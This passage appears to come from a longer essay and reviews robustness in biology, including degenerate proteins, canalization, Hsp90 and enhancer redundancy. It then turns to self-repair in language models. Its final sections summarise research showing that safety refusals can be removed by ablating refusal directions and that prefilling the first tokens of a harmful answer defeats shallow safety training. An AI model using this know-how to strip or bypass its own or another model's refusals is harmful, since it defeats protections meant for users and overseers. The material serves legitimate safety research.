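Now suppose the workshop has a fourth task, W, and the workers form two groups. Everyone in one group is trained for W and X, and everyone in the other for Y and Z. The workshop may have as many people able to do each task as before, but somebody idle at X can now help only with W. The shortage at Z remains, so each group needs its own reserve. With overlapping skills, one small reserve can serve many tasks, and the number of routes from idle workers to a shortage grows quickly as more skills overlap.

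### Simulations of copies and overlapping parts

In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) had already compared the two designs in a computer model of a cell with 16 proteins and 8 traits. Each protein could contribute to two traits and had a fixed capacity to divide between them, and four proteins could contribute to each trait. In the redundant version, the proteins came in sets of identical copies, which works out to four sets of four. In the degenerate version, no two proteins had the same pair of traits, though their pairs could overlap. Both versions started with the same total abilities and the same fitness.

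The researchers then disabled genes. After each loss, the remaining proteins shifted their contributions in small random steps, and the program kept the changes compatible with the original trait levels. A system survived if its fitness stayed within 5 percent of the starting value. Initially, the degenerate systems survived 38 percent of single deletions and the redundant ones 30 percent. The researchers also ran a longer search, of 300,000 steps, for all the combinations of deletions a system could survive. They found about 660 for the degenerate design and 280 for the redundant one. The gap widened in larger systems.

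In the 2010 paper, Whitacre and Bender tested whether chains of reassignment were responsible. They repeated the search, but after a gene was lost, they allowed only proteins that shared a function with the lost protein to change what they did. This permitted direct substitution but blocked everything further along the chain. The redundant systems did exactly as well as before because they had no such chains. The degenerate systems lost their advantage and fell to the same level. Roughly half of their robustness had come from proteins with no function in common with the missing one.

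In this model, a partly overlapping protein was no better than an exact copy at covering for a neighbour. All of the benefit came from the network of overlaps. Most individual adjustments were very small, which would make them hard to detect in a living cell. Adding a little spare capacity spread the response over more proteins, but adding more than about 2 percent made hardly any further difference.

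Whitacre and Bender point out that an earlier analysis of yeast also attributed about half of mutational robustness to such distributed effects. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because many mechanisms other than chains of reassignment could produce a similar fraction. The model's assumptions also favour degeneracy. They are that nearly any two functions can go together in one protein, that contributions simply add up, and that the system already tends towards the right trait levels, which a real cell needs regulation to achieve. Whitacre lists how much degeneracy contributes to biological robustness overall as unknown.

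Degeneracy may be easier for evolution to keep than redundancy, since a degenerate part, like Sir2, usually has its own function, which selection maintains. Whitacre and Bender also suggest that mutations can damage other genes without any visible effect while a degenerate gene covers for them. The organism then depends on that cover, so selection begins to preserve it.

### Different parts and shared weaknesses

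The more familiar argument for degeneracy is that parts built differently are likely to have different weaknesses, so a single event is less likely to disable them all. For example, bad fuel can stop both of a boat's engines but has no effect on its sails or oars.

The pⁿ formula for n spare copies, each failing with probability p, assumed independent failures. Suppose there is also a probability c that some common cause disables all of them at once. Then

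P(all n parts fail) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If each part fails with probability p = 0.01 and there is no common cause, two parts fail together once in 10,000 cases. A common cause with a probability of 0.001 that disables both parts makes joint failure 11 times as likely. Adding more copies cannot bring the probability of joint failure below 0.001. Replacing one copy with a different kind of part can, provided that the common cause does not affect the new part.

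The argument often weakens at that proviso, because parts that do the same job usually share an input, a target or some supporting machinery. Glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway start from the same modified form of glucose, so a cell that has run out of it can use neither. All codons depend on the same machinery for building proteins. By analogy, two safeguards in a language model might work differently and still fail together if both depended on the same internal signal. A difference in structure is a reason to expect different weaknesses, but testing whether they differ requires disturbing the system and recording which parts fail together.

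The simulations do not provide such a test. They disabled individual genes at random in both designs, so identical proteins were no more likely to fail together than different ones. Whitacre and Bender base the claim about weaknesses on comparisons with ecosystems, investment portfolios and machine-learning systems that combine several models. They also grant that redundancy is cheaper at scale, easier to understand and manage, and effective in predictable conditions.

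### Degeneracy and the search for new functions

Although most mutations leave a robust organism unchanged, it may still evolve readily because harmless mutations accumulate. Genotypes that have the same fitness and are connected by single mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift across this network without harm until it is one mutation away from a phenotype that no single mutation could have produced from its starting genotype. Ciliberti and colleagues found that simulated gene networks had very large neutral networks with a wide variety of phenotypes just outside them.

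Whitacre and Bender argue that robustness has to come from degeneracy to give a system access to many new phenotypes, and that a large neutral network is not enough. In their simulations, about 1,900 distinct phenotypes lay one mutation away from the degenerate systems' neutral network, compared with about 90 for the redundant systems. Network size could not explain the difference, because adding spare genes made both designs more robust and enlarged their neutral networks, but only the degenerate systems gained many new phenotypes. The spread of the networks could not explain it either. At a size of 800 genotypes, the average shortest route between two of them was 12.4 mutations in the degenerate systems and 10.8 in the redundant ones.

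This is probably because it makes no difference which protein is lost from a set of four identical ones, so many different mutations have the same result. When each protein has its own pair of functions, the abilities that remain depend on which protein is lost.

But the model's "new phenotypes" are far from being new functions. Every mutation in it disabled a gene, and Whitacre and Bender deliberately left out mutations that create new abilities. They counted only phenotypes whose fitness was noticeably below the system's original fitness, so the figure of 1,900 counts different ways to fail. They acknowledge that degeneracy increases the number of ways a system can fail, and suggest that this variety also creates opportunities for innovation. Some of those failures might be useful in a different environment, but the simulations did not test this.

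Whitacre and Bender nevertheless conclude that degeneracy could be a precondition for evolvability, the capacity to produce new inherited forms. That goes well beyond the evidence, which by Whitacre's own summary consists of abstract simulations of evolution. He adds that systems designed by people are often robust but hard to adapt, though he calls the evidence for this anecdotal, and he suspects the cause is that planners avoid overlapping functions.

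## Canalization, in which development reaches the same result despite disturbance

Canalization is a property of the whole process that builds an organism, whereas redundancy and degeneracy depend on parts that can stand in for lost ones. The British biologist Conrad Waddington introduced the idea in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters* (1942). He observed that normal animals of a species vary much less in appearance than animals of most mutant strains, and he inferred that natural selection had made normal development hard to divert.

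Waddington wanted to explain traits such as the calluses of ostriches. These thick patches of skin look like a response to rubbing, but they form inside the egg, before any rubbing. The birds seem to have inherited something their ancestors acquired during life, which genetics had ruled out. As Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla recount in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* (2007), Waddington proposed that ancestral ostriches grew calluses only when chafed, and that the birds that responded most readily left more offspring. Over many generations, the response needed less chafing, and eventually none.

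### The landscape of valleys

Waddington later pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside lined with valleys. The ball's position across the slope represents the state of a cell, and its progress downhill represents time. The valleys fork as they descend, and each valley at the bottom corresponds to a mature cell type, such as muscle or nerve. If a small disturbance pushes the ball up the side of a valley, it rolls back. A large disturbance can push it over the ridge into another valley, and near a fork a smaller one may be enough.

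Biologists now describe the bottom of a valley as an attractor, a pattern of gene activity to which similar patterns return. Waddington was also concerned with the stability of the path, for which Matsushita and Kaneko (2019), in *Homeorhesis in Waddington's Landscape by Epigenetic Feedback Regulation*, use his word homeorhesis. Body temperature returns to a fixed value after a chill, which is stability of a state. A child who stops growing during an illness often grows unusually fast afterwards, until they reach the height expected for their age on their earlier growth curve, which is stability of a path. Examining adults would not show whether they had caught up at once as children or reached the same height by a different route. According to *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, Waddington thought that the stability of these paths made development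 tolerant of both mutations and environmental change.

Matsushita and Kaneko built a model of how the valleys might deepen. Each gene i has an activity xᵢ, between −1 (off) and 1 (on), and a quantity θᵢ that sets how easily other genes can switch it on. The activity changes quickly, while θᵢ usually follows more slowly:

dθᵢ/dt = v × (a × xᵢ − θᵢ)

Here a is the strength of the feedback and v is its speed. The feedback makes active genes easier to keep on and inactive genes harder to switch on, so the cell gradually commits to its current pattern. If the feedback is strong and very fast, the cell commits to whatever pattern it started with, and any early disturbance becomes permanent. But about 20 percent of randomly wired ten-gene networks had an intermediate range of speeds at which different starting patterns could converge before the cell committed. These networks could produce both forking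 valleys and stable paths.

Raju and Siggia (2023), in *A geometrical perspective on development*, explain that the height of the ground in this picture does not determine the route. Two systems can have the same valleys and resting points, yet cells may take very different paths between them. The picture also shows a fixed hillside, whereas mutations and signals from outside the cell can reshape it during development. In the worm *C. elegans*, for example, a signal from the anchor cell causes its neighbours to build the vulva, and the effect of destroying the anchor cell depends on when it happens. If researchers destroy it early, none of the neighbours takes on a vulval role. If they destroy it late, the vulva develops normally, and at intermediate times the two vulval cell types appear in equal proportions.

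It is also unclear whether the ball stands for a single cell or a whole organism, because Waddington used the picture for both. The difference matters because embryonic cells signal to one another and so help shape their neighbours' landscapes.

### Heat shock and the crossveinless flies

Waddington used fruit flies to test his account of the ostriches. In the experiment he reported in *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character*, he took pupae 21 to 23 hours after they had begun to pupate and kept them at 40°C for four hours. About 40 percent grew into adults with a break in one of the small veins that cross the wing, a defect like that caused by a known mutation. He bred one line from these "crossveinless" flies and another from flies that had stayed normal, and repeated the heat treatment in every generation.

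After 15 generations, the heat produced the defect in more than 90 percent of the first line and fewer than 16 percent of the second. In generation 12, crossveinless flies had begun to appear in the first line even from pupae that he had not heated. By generation 16, they made up about 1 to 2 percent of the untreated flies, according to *A Systems View of Waddington's Genetic Assimilation*. Waddington called this process genetic assimilation. He obtained a similar result with ether, which causes some flies to develop a second thorax.

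A caption in *Evolution of genetic assimilation* gives the usual explanation, which doesn't require heat to change genes in a useful direction. Suppose a fly loses the crossvein when its level of some factor exceeds a threshold. The level varies from fly to fly, partly for genetic reasons, but in an ordinary population no fly reaches the threshold. Heat lowers the threshold, so the flies with the highest levels become crossveinless, and a breeder can select them. Their descendants have higher levels on average, and eventually a few exceed the threshold even without heat.

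Waddington's figures allow a rough estimate of how few untreated flies exceeded the ordinary threshold before selection, if the levels follow a bell curve with a constant standard deviation. If 40 percent of heated flies exceeded the lowered threshold before selection and 90 percent did afterwards, selection raised the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. If 1 to 2 percent of untreated flies exceeded the ordinary threshold after selection, only about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 18,000 would have done so before it. A breeder could easily have missed such flies, even though the genetic differences that produced them were already common.

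Waddington had good evidence that those differences existed before the experiment. In *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* (2015), Denis Noble quotes his report that assimilation failed in inbred lines, which have little genetic variation. In 2017 Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the heat experiments, sequenced the flies' DNA and found that new mutations could also drive the process, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes. Some of these mutations were insertions of heat-activated transposons, which are stretches of DNA that can move around the genome.

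### Hsp90 and hidden variation

Waddington did not know what kept the differences hidden. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist identified one candidate, Hsp90. It is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins reach or keep their working shape. Under normal conditions it mainly supports proteins that carry signals controlling when cells divide and what they become. Heat stress damages many other proteins, which also bind Hsp90, leaving less of it for the signalling proteins.

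Rutherford and Lindquist studied flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene, and normal flies in which a drug had partly disabled the protein. Most of the flies looked normal, but a few had defects, which could affect nearly any adult structure, including wings, legs, eyes and bristles. The type of defect depended on the flies' ancestry. Lindquist told Harvard Magazine that flies from England had odd legs, while flies from California had odd eyestalks. Hsp90 was impaired in all of them, so the different defects suggested that the protein normally conceals genetic differences between flies.

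These defects also responded to selection. Rutherford and colleagues started with a single male with a deformed eye and, in the fourth generation, divided his descendants into three lines selected for the deformity and three selected against it. By generation 15, about 80 to 90 percent of flies in the first three lines had deformed eyes, compared with almost none in the others. The original Hsp90 mutation had meanwhile disappeared from both sets of lines because it reduced the flies' fitness. As in the crossveinless flies, the trait now appeared without the disturbance that had revealed it.

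While Hsp90 is plentiful, a slightly weak signalling pathway still works well enough. Selection therefore does not remove the variants that weaken it, and they can spread by chance. A shortage of Hsp90 weakens many pathways at once, and in some flies the combined effect crosses a threshold. Rutherford and colleagues think many of the hidden variants lie in proteins that work alongside Hsp90-dependent proteins but do not need Hsp90 themselves.

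This interpretation has the same weakness as Waddington's. Hsp90 helps keep transposons inactive in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so a shortage can cause new mutations as well as reveal old ones. Defects that recur in a particular strain are easier to explain by variants the strain already carries, but new transposon insertions may explain some of the others. Hsp90 also does not buffer every trait. Reducing it had little effect on traits that normally vary from fly to fly, and the symmetry between left and right wings did not depend on it.

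### Several enhancers for one gene

The control of individual genes shows in more detail how canalization can work. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA, often far from the gene it controls, that raises the gene's activity in certain tissues at certain times. Proteins attach to the enhancer, the DNA folds to bring the enhancer close to the gene, and the cell then reads the gene more often. Mammals have about ten times as many enhancers as genes, and several enhancers often control one gene in the same tissue.

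In *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development*, Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues (2018) deleted ten limb enhancers from mice, one at a time. Each enhancer was near a gene needed for limb development and had changed little during evolution, which normally suggests an important function. None of the deletions visibly altered the limb skeleton, and nine of the ten caused no significant change in the activity of the nearby gene.

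The researchers then deleted enhancers in pairs. Mice missing two enhancers of the gene *Gli3* had an extra digit on each forelimb. In mice missing two enhancers of *Shox2*, the bony part of the thigh bone was shorter. Deleting a third pair, near *Sox9*, had no visible effect, perhaps because other enhancers compensated.

To test whether single enhancers really contributed nothing, Osterwalder and colleagues repeated the deletions in mice with only one working copy of the gene. For *Gli3*, the forelimbs developed as follows.

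| Working copies of *Gli3* | Both enhancers present | One enhancer missing | Both enhancers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Five digits | Five digits | Duplicated thumb |
| One | Five digits, with a split thumb | Six digits | Seven digits |

Each enhancer therefore contributes, but a mouse with two copies of the gene has activity to spare. Osterwalder and colleagues conclude that the enhancers add to one another's effect on gene activity but are redundant in their effect on limb shape. This is possible because shape does not change in proportion to gene activity. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* shows that the mouse face develops normally as long as activity of the gene *Fgf8* stays above about 40 percent of the usual level. In *Spatial regulation by multiple Gremlin1 enhancers provides digit development with cis-regulatory robustness*, mice still grew five digits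 after losing about 80 percent of *Gremlin1* activity, although the gene's enhancers also cooperated to control where in the limb it was active.

This arrangement seems to be common. Osterwalder and colleagues found 1,058 mouse genes with at least five enhancers active in the same tissue, though they inferred these links from patterns of activity and did not test each by deletion. In fruit flies, *Shadow enhancers are pervasive features of developmental regulatory networks* reports enhancers with overlapping activity at 64 percent of the sites examined. The overlap was often only partial, and the differences may explain why evolution has kept these enhancers. They are closer to degenerate parts than to exact copies, so canalization can result from degeneracy combined with a threshold.

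### How canalization evolves

Waddington explained canalization by selection for stable traits. If an intermediate form of a trait is best, any mechanism that holds the trait close to that form should spread. In *Waddington's canalization revisited* (2002), Siegal and Bergman describe a problem with using this argument to explain protection against mutations. Strong selection for the best form also removes harmful variants from the population, so a mechanism that buffers their effects provides little benefit. For much the same reason, selection hardly preserves a fourth copy of a gene.

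Protection against environmental change is easier to explain, because every generation encounters heat, cold and hunger. If the same mechanisms also absorb mutations, mutational robustness could be a by-product of that protection. Ben Lehner tested part of this idea in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, using 4,656 yeast strains, each missing one gene. Strains that grew poorly in more environments also tended to be sickened or killed by more second mutations (ρ = 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank). Strains that were sensitive in these ways also tended to vary more from cell to cell in a constant environment, but this correlation was weaker, around 0.2.

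Much of the scatter around the 0.39 correlation is probably measurement error, since two laboratories' separate measurements of environmental robustness agreed with each other no better than that. Lehner also repeated the analysis without any environment that involved an added chemical, because chemicals can disable proteins much as mutations do, and the correlation held at 0.34.

The result supports the link that the by-product explanation depends on, but it is not evidence that robustness evolved that way. Lehner compared gene deletions in present-day yeast, not populations that had evolved in stable and changeable environments. The correlation might also arise because some deletions leave a cell so weak that almost any further problem harms it.

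Siegal and Bergman proposed that canalization needs neither a best form nor a changing environment. They simulated populations of 500 organisms with ten genes each. The effect of gene j on gene i is a number wᵢⱼ, and the table of these numbers is the organism's genotype. Development starts from a fixed pattern of gene activity and repeats one rule:

sᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ(t))

Here sᵢ(t) is the activity of gene i at step t, and f maps the total into the range from −1 to 1. When the pattern of gene activity stops changing, it becomes the organism's phenotype. An organism whose pattern has not settled within 100 steps dies. To measure sensitivity, the researchers replaced one wᵢⱼ with a random number and recorded how much the final pattern changed.

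Sensitivity to mutation fell quickly under strong selection for one particular pattern, as Waddington would have expected. It also fell when every stable pattern was equally good. This held even when each pair of parents could try again until they produced an offspring whose development settled, which removed the remaining advantage of having more viable offspring. The effect was greatest in the networks with the most connections, which resembles networked buffering. In these networks, the share of mutations that still allowed development to settle rose from 73 to 95 percent over 400 generations, and sensitivity to those mutations also fell.

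Siegal and Bergman admit that it is hard to imagine a natural population in which any stable phenotype will do. But they argue that the need for development to reach a stable state underlies ordinary selection and may produce most of the canalization that biologists attribute to selection for a best form. They therefore want direct evidence before anyone accepts the traditional explanation. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* notes why the Hsp90 experiments do not provide that evidence: a mutation that destabilizes development does not prove that the normal gene evolved to stabilize it.

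Lehner's data do not distinguish between the by-product and network explanations, since a network that settles reliably might absorb both kinds of disturbance. The by-product explanation has more support from living cells, while the network explanation needs fewer assumptions but rests mainly on simulations. When those simulations did not select for a particular pattern, requiring stability made the populations more robust but did not stop them from drifting far from their founders' phenotype.

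### When many hidden differences appear at once

A canalized trait can look unchanged while underlying differences accumulate, and the first sign of them may be a sudden failure. Rutherford and colleagues estimate that halving Hsp90 shifts the signal strength underlying bristle number by more than two standard deviations. Suppose a defect appears only in individuals beyond a threshold three standard deviations from the average, or about 1 in 740. A shift of half a standard deviation towards the threshold raises the share to about 1 in 160, which a small test could still miss. A shift of two standard deviations raises it to about 1 in 6. Because Hsp90 supports many pathways, a severe shortage can push several traits towards their thresholds at once in every member of the population.

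Designers of a system that is robust in this way therefore learn little from seeing it withstand mild disturbances. The same applies to a developer who trains values into a language model early in the hope that they will be canalized. The flies from England and California both looked normal until Hsp90 ran short, and then they developed different defects. Osterwalder and colleagues detected the contribution of single enhancers only after they had removed one copy of the gene, which used up the spare capacity that had been hiding the enhancers' effects.

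## How trained language models compensate for damaged parts

A language model can often keep giving the right answer after researchers remove one of the components that produced it. Developers do not usually train for this, since a model in normal use never loses a part. Researchers who have studied the remaining components disagree about whether they act as backups.

### Direct and total effects

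Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total. The model turns the final total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

In an ablation experiment, researchers run the model twice on the same prompt, the second time replacing one component's output with zeros, an average or its output on an unrelated prompt. The component's direct effect is the change in the score when every other component keeps its original output, and its total effect is the change when later components recompute theirs from the altered input.

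Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer.

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Intact model | Head removed, the rest frozen | Head removed, the rest free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A later layer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The direct effect is 0.5 and the total effect is 0.2, because the later layer restored 0.3. Researchers call the restored part self-repair.

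### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured both quantities in a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays, and ablated whole attention layers and feed-forward blocks one at a time.

"The Hydra Effect" reports that when an attention layer was removed, a later one sometimes contributed more. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late feed-forward blocks also responded. They normally lower the score of the token the model favours, which the paper calls erasure, but they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Repair was weaker near the end of the network, where few later components remained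 to respond.

Earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They suggested that ordinary training might occasionally break components by accident and so favour networks that can tolerate the loss, but they called this conjecture.

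Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They used text like that in the training data and focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it overcorrected, so that the right token scored higher without the head.

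Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before it calculates the logits, a model divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining parts have a larger effect on the logits. If the divisor shrinks by 2 percent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

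Erasure can also look like a backup. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net effect is to add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the final feed-forward block, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

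### Backups or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from components that oppose a signal all the time, which it calls counterweights. Removing the signal also removes their opposition to it, so the score recovers without any component switching on.

A standard ablation cannot distinguish the two accounts because it compares only the intact model with the damaged one. If a later component contributes more to the right answer after an ablation, weakening the original signal in steps would show which kind of component it is.

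| Signal remaining | Contribution of a counterweight | Contribution of a backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.3 | 0 |
| Half | −0.15 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.3 |

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to different doses, written λ. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal activity, at λ = 0 they carried no information about the verdict, and at λ = −1 they had the activity that belonged to a matching statement with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution E should then follow a straight line:

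E(λ) = b + γ × λ

Here b is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection to them. A negative γ indicates a counterweight, and a positive γ indicates a relay, which passes the signal on. A backup that activates only after a failure would instead produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The median prediction error was 9 percent of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The same responses appeared in versions of the models without instruction training, so pretraining is enough to produce them.

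They also tested GPT-2 small on a well-studied task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified heads that supply the name and later heads that seemed to back them up. The intervention could affect ten later heads. Seven of them followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were among the apparent backups.

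The evidence is too narrow to establish that self-repair has a single explanation. The main experiment covers one task, measured at a single token, and the researchers chose components whose outputs were recognisably about truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of a model. The intermediate doses lay between those used for fitting, so the results show that the response is smooth but do not rule out every other smooth curve.

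Three months earlier, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had made a stronger case for real backups, using the same name task. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze those eight heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response was helping to preserve the answer.

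Gong and colleagues look for backups by comparing the effect of removing a component before and after the main components are removed. Removing a backup has a much larger effect once the main components are gone. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Double deletions in yeast provide the same kind of evidence that duplicate genes back each other up.

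The two sets of results are compatible. By Gong and colleagues' measure, the backup heads together already supported the right name before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. A component can have a negative slope and still help throughout if it helps more as the main signal weakens. The dose test is therefore evidence against a backup that stays inactive until a failure, but not against a partly active one whose contribution rises in proportion to the loss.

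### Why repair differs with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into its sources. They removed heads that retrieve the name and accounted for the result with

H = D − R − B − N

where H is the loss in the right name's lead, D is the direct contribution removed, R is the reduction in suppression by heads that normally oppose the answer, B is the net response of all other components, and N is the effect of rescaling. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which R supplied 0.32 and B supplied 0.51. They did not vary the dose, so B may include counterweights that they had not identified as such.

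They then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion weights, after removing the same direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The smallest model recovered slightly more than that, while the largest recovered only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that releasing suppression can restore only as much as the suppression normally takes away, which was about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

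The largest model still had useful backup responses. In a test with more damage, its lead fell by 0.58 when the other heads could respond and by 0.88 when the researchers held selected backup heads at their original outputs. But the net response was too small to make up most of the loss.

Gupta and colleagues also damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights less precisely, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose, though not steadily, from 55 percent in the smallest model to 91 percent in the largest. These results concern one simple task and models far smaller than today's leading systems, but they are a reason not to assume that repair in a small research model will carry over to a large one.

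### The geometry of refusal

Refusal matters more for safety than completing a sentence with the right name. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a single refusal direction made several models comply with harmful requests. If refusal had several directions, a model might keep refusing after losing one.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found more than one direction that affects refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. These directions form a cone, made by mixing a few basic directions in any positive proportions. Strengthening any direction in the cone made refusal more likely, and removing it made refusal less likely. They found cones with up to five basic directions in every model they tested.

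The basic directions were at right angles to each other, but removing one can still weaken the others. Their strength stays the same within that layer, but the next layer works with the altered activity, and its calculations can reduce it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in experiments, where removing one direction reduced the presence of another in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Let x be the model's activity at some layer, and let x₋ₐ and x₋ᵦ be the activity at that layer when direction a or direction b has been removed throughout the model. The directions are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

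cos(x, a) = cos(x₋ᵦ, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x₋ₐ, b)

Researchers found several directions in the model's activity that influenced refusal and were largely unaffected by each other's removal. When one was removed, the activity still lined up about as closely with the others, as measured by cosine. Each additional direction tended to have less influence on refusal. Removing several together weakened refusal more than removing one, which suggests that they contribute different things.

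These directions are independent in this sense, but they could not fully replace one another. Removing one weakened refusal even though the others remained at nearly full strength. The search also favoured this outcome, because it looked for directions whose removal alone would make the model comply. If a model had two signals that could each sustain refusal, it would still refuse after losing either one, so the search would tend to miss both.

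In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for different directions behind different reasons to refuse. Their eleven datasets included harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma, the directions calculated from these datasets typically had pairwise cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly distinct.

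But strengthening almost any of these directions had much the same effect in all three models tested. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. Some produced moral objections, for example, while others produced statements that the model was not human. When the researchers broke the activity in two of the models into smaller features, they found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared, plus others specific to particular topics or styles.

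The shared core also made refusal vulnerable to a single intervention. On a mixed set of harmful requests, removing a direction calculated from a single dataset usually left most refusals in place, but removing one calculated from all eleven datasets eliminated between 70 and 87 percent of them, depending on the model. An experimenter who had tried only the separate directions could have mistaken the surviving refusals for evidence of independent backups.

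Refusal shows some signs of having real backups. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found features in a Gemma and a Llama model that were inactive until the researchers suppressed others, and that then helped to sustain refusal. This looks like a backup switching on, but the method registers a feature only when its signal is strong enough, so a signal that grew gradually could look the same. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a small model in which several features made up the refusal direction, but only one carried its causal effect.

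### Several signals and working backups

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signals add up to at least 1, and three independent signals contribute 0.4 each. The total is 1.2, so the model refuses. If it loses any one signal, the total falls to 0.8 and it complies, so none of the signals is a backup for the others. Any one of them would cause refusal by itself if tripled, so an experiment that only amplifies signals could make each look sufficient.

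If each signal normally contributed 1, the model could lose any two and still refuse. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test each signal alone at its normal strength, removing all the others and checking whether the model still refuses. A developer who trains several refusal mechanisms into a model needs the same test, because counting the mechanisms does not show whether any of them can sustain refusal alone.

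## Spreading safe behaviour across the whole response

A model could also have backups at different points in its answer. It writes one token at a time and recalculates the probabilities after each one, so it could in principle refuse at any position. How well the later positions work as backups depends on how training changed the model's behaviour there.

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a request x and a harmful answer made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on,

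P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so training can make it tiny by shrinking only the first. Suppose a model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 but treats every later word as it would have without safety training. It will nearly always refuse, and it will pass a test that simply sends it harmful requests. But the opening is a single point of failure, because the model has no protection left if anything gets it past the first word.

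### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real safety training had worked much like this. They tested Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama model began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. They also tested the base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. When they started these models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent in Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent in Gemma. The base models had already learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training needed to supply only the opening.

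To find out whether it had done more than that, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared each safety-trained model with its base model at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in bits is

D = Σ p(v) × log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability the base model gives it, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the two models make identical predictions, D is zero. If the base model would comply with probability 0.9 and refuse with probability 0.1, and safety training changes these to 0.01 and 0.99, D is about 3.2 bits.

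The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after them. This pattern, which Qi and colleagues called shallow safety alignment, left the models with little resistance once an answer had started badly. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, and when given 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 percent. An answer can also start badly without an attacker, because the software picks tokens partly at random and can stray from the usual refusal.

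### Why training concentrates on the opening

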